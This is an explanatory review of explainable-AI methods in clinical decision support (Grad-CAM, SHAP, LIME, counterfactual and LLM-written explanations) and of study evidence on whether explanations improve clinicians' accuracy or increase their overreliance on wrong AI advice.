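# When AI explanations mislead clinicians: overreliance, misleading explanations and easy cases

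## What is an AI explanation in medicine, and when does a clinician rely on AI too much?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, applied fixed rules. Many current ones use machine learning. Developers train a model on past records or scans, and the model turns a new patient's data into an output such as a diagnosis or a risk score. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model runs in the background on the patient's health record and a screen displays alerts and recommendations, sometimes with explanations. The clinician makes the final decision.

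Explainable AI refers to methods that accompany an AI output with information about why the system produced it. Some models hardly need such methods. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) gives linear regression and decision trees as examples, since a reader can follow the weights or branches directly, at least while the model is small. Nobody can read a deep neural network that way, so a separate algorithm must explain its output afterwards, often by approximating the network with a simpler model.

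Our running example is an imagined tool that reads chest X-rays. A radiologist opens an X-ray, and the tool displays the word "pneumonia" and a heatmap over the image, with the warmest colours over the lower right lung. The tool is right more often than not, and the heatmap is meant to help the radiologist notice its mistakes.

### How each type of explanation works

The heatmap is one kind of attribution explanation. Attribution explanations use a heatmap or a list of scores to show which parts of the input most influenced the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced a common method for making these heatmaps in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which are image models that pass a picture through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that each show where in the picture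 one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if each value in a grid rose slightly, and averages those changes to get the grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the areas that push the score up. In symbols, the heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is a feature map and αₖ is its weight.

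The resulting map is coarse. In networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest film 35 cm wide, one cell would cover about 2.5 cm, which is larger than many of the things radiologists look for. The map also doesn't show what the network responded to within a highlighted area. With a photograph of a cat, Grad-CAM located the animal easily but did not show why the network had called it a "tiger cat", and the researchers had to combine it with a finer-grained method to bring out the stripes. Similarly, a highlighted patch over the right lung could mean that the network responded to the cloudy area typical of pneumonia, or to a monitoring lead lying across it.

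For tools that work on lists of measurements, the usual attribution is a set of scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a method called SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. The order matters when features interact, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

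Suppose the average predicted risk of pneumonia is 20%. Knowing only that the patient has a fever raises it to 30%, knowing only that their oxygen is low raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. If fever is considered first, it adds 10 points and low oxygen then adds 40. If low oxygen is considered first, it adds 20 points and fever then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, fever adds 20 points and low oxygen adds 30, which together make up the 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

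Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. That guarantee applies to the exact scores, but software normally estimates them because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Some estimation methods assume that features vary independently, which is not true of fever and white-cell count.

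LIME, a slightly older method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's medical illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For pictures, the parts are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out, so it can't explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. LIME would also fail to reveal that an X-ray model was responding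 to the overall brightness of films from one hospital's machine.

Example-based explanations show other cases to compare with the whole input. For the chest film, these might be three earlier films that the model represents most similarly, each with its confirmed diagnosis. They might also be altered versions of the current film. An explanation that shows what change in the input would change the output is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, it might show the same chest with the cloudy area faded until the output changes from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". Amann and colleagues observe that counterfactuals are easy to understand because people often explain things to each other through such contrasts. They add that finding a meaningful one can be difficult and take a lot of computing time. Many alterations to an image will change a model's output without resembling anything that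 happens in a lung.

A concept-based explanation uses clinical features, such as anatomical landmarks or named findings. Instead of a heatmap, the tool might list "consolidation in the right lower lobe: present" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid) and "fluid around the lung: absent". Developers can train the model in two stages, so that it predicts the findings and then computes the diagnosis from those findings alone, which ties the diagnosis to the list. They can also test whether a finished model's internal activity shifts consistently when a finding is present, but this establishes only an association between the findings and the diagnosis.

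Written rationales are explanations in ordinary prose, which language models now produce readily. The model that outputs "pneumonia" can also write a paragraph about the cloudy area and the fever. It generates that paragraph the same way it generates any other text, so the paragraph may not describe the computation behind the diagnosis. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, notes that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

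A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Most of the clinical evidence on explanations concerns attributions or closely related methods, and it comes from small studies. Gambetti and colleagues found 31 studies that evaluated explanations in clinical decision support with users. Over 80% of them used methods applied after the model was trained, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

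### Why developers expected explanations to help

The argument for explanations is that people can check them against what they already know. If the heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights the patient's shoulder, a radiologist can reject the diagnosis, knowing that pneumonia does not occur there. Ribeiro and colleagues argued more generally that people usually have some knowledge of the subject, and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. They also cited a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. That fault would be hard to spot from the predictions alone, but easy to spot in a list of reasons that included "patient ID".

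They tested the idea in a non-clinical experiment, training a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. The photographs were chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model in effect detected snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a feature it might use. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

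This effect is real, but the conditions favored it. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, the researchers had deliberately built a bad model, and snow is obviously not part of a wolf. The researchers also asked about the model as a whole, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether to accept one answer about one patient, from a tool that may be generally good but wrong in that case.

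Heatmaps have also helped developers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs and saw from its heatmaps that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A developer can look through many heatmaps, notice a pattern and fix the model, but a radiologist working through a queue of films sees one heatmap at a time and cannot retrain the model.

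Developers also had another reason for adding explanations: to persuade clinicians to use their systems. Clinicians often ignore decision support, and Amann and colleagues describe explainability as a frequently proposed way to win their trust and increase use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations increased people's acceptance of film recommendations. An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to accept any advice helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong.

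### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Reliance is how a person acts on advice. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, such as when a tool outputs "pneumonia" for a patient who does not have it and the radiologist reports pneumonia. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, such as when the patient does have pneumonia and the radiologist dismisses the tool's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

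Underreliance also matters in medicine. Amann and colleagues studied a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, and in a retrospective study the system alone detected a higher share, and did so faster. But a randomised trial found no significant difference in detection between dispatchers who received the alerts and those who did not, because the dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts adequately. The system did not explain what in the call had triggered an alert, which may have contributed, but so could the many false alarms it produced.

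Researchers have often confused trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behavior. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows an older definition of trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In the paper's example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but follow the advice because it is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice as mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system, regardless of how they feel about it.

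*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between participants' answers on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed them. So a survey in which clinicians say they trust a tool more once it has heatmaps is weak evidence about whether they will follow its wrong answers.

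Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, name it among the causes of overreliance, but the two are distinct. A radiologist without automation bias can still accept an AI's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia because the film is ambiguous, or because they had already reached the same diagnosis on their own.

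That last possibility makes reliance hard to measure, because when the radiologist and the tool agree, an observer cannot tell whether the tool had any influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, show them the advice, and then ask for a final decision. They count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and calculate how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. By this stricter standard, overreliance occurs only when someone abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

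The design has drawbacks. In many real workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start, as it would be with the chest film, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may also anchor on their first answer. When the advice appears immediately, researchers can only count how often people accept wrong advice, whatever they would have thought alone. Researchers call both counts "overreliance". Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures, 20 of which tested novices, and found them about evenly divided between this broader count and the stricter one.

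### How accuracy can rise while overreliance worsens

On a yes/no question such as "pneumonia or not?", a clinician with an AI tool can end up right by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues build their analysis on this sum. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then:

accuracy = p × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong advice)

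The formula needs a yes/no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With a longer list of diagnoses, a clinician could reject one wrong answer and choose another. Some experiments report the sum as a single score, so readers can't tell which of its two terms changed. For example, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) measures appropriate reliance as the chance that a person matches a correct prediction or departs from an incorrect one, and notes that this is effectively decision accuracy.

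An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that without explanations, radiologists accept 70% of the tool's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With heatmaps, they accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Here are the results for 100 films at each of two hospitals, one where the tool is right on 80 films and one where it is right on 60.

| Outcome per 100 films | AI right on 80, no explanation | AI right on 80, with explanation | AI right on 60, no explanation | AI right on 60, with explanation |
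|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 56 | 64 | 42 | 48 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **68** | **72** | **66** | **64** |
| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 24 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

The radiologists behave identically at both hospitals. Heatmaps raise correct decisions from 68 to 72 at one and lower them from 66 to 64 at the other. At both, the radiologists become worse at telling right advice from wrong, and the gap between how often they accept each shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. If a study at the hospital with the more accurate AI reported only the rise from 68 to 72, the heatmaps would look like a success, even though the radiologists accepted 50% more wrong answers.

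Explanations raise accuracy by 10 percentage points on the cases where the AI is right and lower it by 20 on the cases where it is wrong. These effects cancel when the AI is right in two-thirds of cases, since 0.10 × p = 0.20 × (1 − p) gives p = 2/3. Overall accuracy rises if the AI is right more often than that and falls if it is right less often.

A hospital may not know whether explanations will help or hurt its clinicians' decisions, because a model's accuracy in testing can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. In a non-clinical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a text classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data from its original source but 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. With these acceptance rates, the same explanations would have helped on the original data and hurt on the web pages.

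An explanation could raise a reader's accuracy just by persuading them to accept more of the AI's answers, even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when a reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, expected accuracy rises steadily with that rate, provided the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right on 70% of cases, a reader who accepts half of its answers at random will be right 50% of the time, and one who accepts 90% at random will be right 66% of the time.

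*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real experiment with a milder result than the invented example. The experiment tested AI advice based on several types of data, with and without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

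## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate than the AI's answer alone?

Suppose radiologists read chest films more accurately when a tool gives them an answer about pneumonia and a heatmap to explain it. The answer alone might account for the whole improvement. To find out what the heatmap contributes, researchers have to compare the full tool with a version that shows only the answer.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel and averages the result over several copies of the scan with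 random noise added. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and the heatmap.

Showing neurosurgeons the AI's prediction with a heatmap explaining it raised their accuracy by six percentage points compared with no AI. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Over 875 readings (35 neurosurgeons and 25 scans), 0.8 points is about seven more correct answers. The neurosurgeons saw the heatmap last, so some of those seven may have come from taking another look at the scan. Some neurosurgeons changed their answers because of the heatmap, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

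The experiment was too small to reliably detect such a slight benefit, so it does not prove that the heatmap was useless. With two separate sets of readings, researchers would need about 26,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%. Jin and colleagues had the same people read the same scans each time, which reduces the number needed, though probably not to the 875 they had. If the benefit is real, it amounts to one more correct reading in every 125.

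### What two reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI decision support, published between June 2013 and May 2025. The reviewers required at least 30 decision-makers per study so that the results would apply to clinicians in general, not just a few individuals. Few studies in this field are that large. After reading the candidate papers in full, the reviewers rejected 222 for having too few participants, more than for any other reason.

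Thirteen of the 45 studies tested whether explanations affected performance, usually measured as the percentage of correct decisions. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI.

The results do not follow a clear pattern by specialty. The five positive studies include one on telehealth screening for strep throat and one on a retinal disease. The two negative studies were on skin cancer and diagnosis by specialist optometrists, so both groups include eye disease. The explanations also varied widely, because Jackson and colleagues counted anything that a study's researchers described as intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions. In one of the positive studies, on chest X-rays, explanations of the individual decision improved performance more than general information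 about the model did. This finding compares two kinds of explanation, so it is only indirect evidence on whether to show one at all.

Counting studies in this way gives each one equal weight, whatever the size of its effect, and treats a study too small to detect a modest benefit as showing "no effect". The six studies in that group could therefore have missed a small improvement. There could also have been effects that cancelled out, because Jackson and colleagues found that explanations led clinicians to accept more right advice in some studies and more wrong advice in others.

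A meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes across studies, could detect a small average benefit that individual studies miss. But Ud Din and colleagues judged one infeasible for medical imaging because the studies differed too much in their scans, specialties, explanations, designs and outcome measures.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies found in a search up to November 2025. They set no minimum number of participants, so most of the studies are small. The median study had 10 clinicians, and 65% had 10 or fewer. The largest had 118 participants, but these were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They classed every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, regardless of its design.

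The table gives their counts for studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The first three rows are based largely on clinicians' own ratings, and they show that clinicians generally like explanations. The last row seems to show that explanations also improve diagnosis, and 23 of 34 is a much higher proportion than the five of 13 that Jackson and colleagues counted.

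However, the 68% overstates the evidence for explanations, because the reviewers combined studies that compared explained AI with unexplained AI and studies that compared it with no AI at all. They counted the neurosurgeon experiment as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although elsewhere in the review they report that the heatmap added no significant improvement. Jackson and colleagues classified the same experiment as "no effect". Reclassifying it would only lower the 68% to 65%, but it is unclear from the counts how many of the other 22 positive studies have the same problem.

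Some of the positive results also come from very small studies. Ud Din and colleagues mention two studies of heatmaps and similar methods, with nine and four clinicians, that reported better diagnostic accuracy in before-and-after comparisons.

The better studies are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe effects on clinicians' diagnoses for three of their eight low-risk studies, and none of the three found that explanations helped. One is the neurosurgeon experiment. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and were less accurate than with the simplest version of the AI. The third took place in a working emergency department.

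### Small average effects and large individual differences

In 2020, Carlile and colleagues deployed an emergency department tool that read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. It showed 45 physicians its predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their ordinary work. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the model was highly accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because the physicians saw the predictions and heatmaps together, their effects cannot be separated. The result suggests that adding a heatmap is not enough to make busy doctors act on an accurate prediction.

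In a more recent deployment, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that explains its output in real time while clinicians use ultrasound to grade the narrowing of arteries in the neck. Unlike the earlier deployment, this one significantly improved diagnosis across three centres, according to Ud Din and colleagues, but their summary does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Only four of their 51 studies involved real or nearly real patient encounters, so there is little evidence on whether explanations help in routine care.

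Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the explanation more cleanly in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each of 16 cases, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an attribution explanation listing the measurements that had mattered most.

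The researchers then calculated how far each kind of advice shifted prescriptions, in either direction, from what doctors chose without advice. The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85. For the vasopressor, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. So the AI's recommendation influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence.

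Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanation was also basic, and several doctors said the measurements it listed did not seem physiologically plausible. Or the doctors may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring the explanation because they faced one demanding case after another.

This experiment measured influence rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients. The explanations may have led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely, which could have improved the prescriptions without changing the average shift. Researchers can only test for this on a task with a known right answer.

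Estimating the age of a fetus is such a task. At Oxford, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age from ultrasound images. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation was example-based, with images and heatmaps showing which parts of earlier scans the model had matched to the present one, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week fetus they have seen before.

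Working alone, the readers were off by an average of 23.5 days. The error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model by itself was off by 9.4 days, so the readers would have done better, on average, to accept its estimates unchanged.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Some readers became more accurate with explanations and others less accurate. One reader agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time, both before and after seeing explanations. Nicolson and colleagues looked for predictors of who would benefit, including age, clinical experience and prior opinions of AI, and found none that could be known in advance.

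However, the readers seemed to have some idea of their own improvement. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk (the correlation was 0.74), although with only ten readers, one or two people can produce or destroy a correlation. In contrast, the intensive-care doctors who found the explanations useful did not follow the explained recommendations any more closely than the others did. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the first concerns accuracy and the second concerns influence.

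Ten readers are also too few for the main result to rule out a benefit of a day or two. The researchers analysed the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which usually makes it harder to detect a change within the same people. The readers may also have deferred to the model more than they would have on familiar work, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and nobody had trained these readers to do it by eye.

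With explanations, readers became slightly more confident in their estimates (the average rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale), but they did not report trusting the model more. By the end of the study, they were less willing than at the start to use machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some readers lost trust because the model's explanations did not match how they judged the images themselves.

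### Where explanations improved decisions

The most substantial recent result in favour of explanations concerns bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants from ten countries read 50 head CT scans on three separate occasions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The order varied, so the annotations did not always come last.

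Gaube and colleagues found that the annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved diagnostic performance, particularly on the more difficult scans that contained a bleed. It also made readers more confident, and they found it more useful than the plain prediction. The study had 125 readers and compared the annotated advice with a version of the AI without annotations, so it is stronger evidence than most of the imaging studies.

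*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on what appears to be the same experiment, now published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 novices took part, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For example, a reader who would be right on 80% of scans alone would go from odds of 4 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, or 88% right.

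That figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction as well as that of the annotations, as did the six-point rise among the neurosurgeons. It also covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations themselves contributed to accuracy, but Yesil gives no matching figure for annotated advice against plain advice, so the size of that contribution remains unclear.

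Each reader received 40 pieces of correct advice and ten pieces of wrong advice, so readers could become more accurate just by accepting more of it, as with the more accurate AI in the earlier two-hospital example. This imbalance may partly explain why Gaube and colleagues found underreliance more harmful overall than overreliance.

Annotations could help with real bleeds, though, by showing readers where to look. A small bleed on a CT scan is easy to overlook, but once it is marked, readers can often recognise it and judge for themselves. If that is what happened, the annotation need not have told readers anything about how the model worked. This would also fit the reading times, since readers were not significantly faster with annotated advice than they were alone.

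Other positive results depend on who is reading or on the form of the explanation. One of the five positive studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues tested physicians on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the study suggests that the advice may mainly benefit doctors who do not specialise in reading X-rays, such as internal and emergency medicine doctors.

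Most of this research predates the use of language models in clinics. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used a language model, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice themselves. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly checked whether language models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations affected doctors. They tested several ways of presenting a model's answer to radiologists. According to HealthManagement.org's summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well.

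A study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 is less favourable to explanations. Xu and colleagues showed clinicians a model's prediction either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation written by a language model. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights, in what appears to be an account of the same study, adds that accuracy with the written explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with the prediction alone. However, the written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful even if accuracy doesn't improve, because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

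## Do explanations make clinicians accept wrong advice?

Suppose the chest X-ray tool outputs "pneumonia" for a patient who has heart failure, and the radiologist reports pneumonia. The radiologist may have been persuaded by the answer alone, regardless of the heatmap. The radiologist may have missed a clue in the heatmap that the tool was wrong. Or the heatmap may have convinced the radiologist to accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected.

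Wrong advice may sway clinicians even without an explanation, explanations may fail to prevent this, and explanations may make it worse. To test the first claim, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without unexplained advice. To test either of the other two, they have to compare decisions made on wrong advice with and without an explanation. Two of the studies below report worrying rates of overreliance among clinicians who saw explanations, but neither made this second comparison, so the explanations may not be the cause.

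### Wrong advice is persuasive without an explanation

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested 223 physicians in two online experiments that involved no explanations. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease, one at a time, deciding whether to give a drug and then seeing whether the patient recovered. Labels supposedly from an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, since the drug had the same effect in both groups.

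In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, so about five fewer patients would recover because of the false label.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 0 for both groups, but the average was 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others.

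Every physician saw both labels, on patients who did not otherwise differ, so the labels must have caused the gap between the ratings of 68 and 47. Both ratings may be high for reasons other than the AI. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the study had no group without labels to measure that tendency on its own.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and in ordinary practice doctors use classification systems that others have already tested. These reasons justify the early treatment decisions better than the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

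The task was also very artificial, but a study of a more familiar task found similar evidence. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of anything that accompanied it.

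The same is true of a pathology experiment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, again with an AI's estimate on the screen. One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

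In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of the line switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. This is the study's "automation bias rate" of 7%. In another 29 estimates, an expert who had been on the wrong side switched to the right side, again matching the AI. Overall, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image.

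The 7% is hard to interpret. It understates how often experts yield to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In those cases, the expert could not have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who repeats a rough visual estimate after two weeks will sometimes fall on the other side of the line by chance. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

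The interface displayed prototype images that explained the model's reasoning and marked the cells it had detected, so the experiment also isn't evidence about unexplained advice. Rosbach and colleagues say the prototypes may have made the experts trust and rely on the AI more.

Rates like this also depend on how often the AI is wrong. The pathology model was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and when they gave up their own diagnosis for the AI's, they were right 96% of the time. After seeing the AI's answers, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis, so overreliance cannot explain the change. Clinicians therefore abandoned a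 correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in at most 13 assessments, or 1% of the total.

Researchers had found similar rates long before heatmaps and SHAP existed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians switched from correct answers to a system's wrong ones in 6% to 11% of cases. Explanations therefore can't be the original cause of overreliance, though they could still reduce it or add to it.

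### Heatmaps did not rescue clinicians from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

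The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six patients with an AI's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of these patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

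| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians' performance dropped by 9.1 points when they saw the biased predictions with explanations and by 11.3 points when they saw them without explanations. Most or all of the harm therefore came from the predictions. A paper that quotes only the 9.1-point drop can give the impression that explanations mislead clinicians.

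The explanations may have reduced that harm a little, but the difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations could have undone more than half of the harm, done nothing, or added slightly to it. The trial makes a large harmful effect unlikely, at least for this kind of explanation and error.

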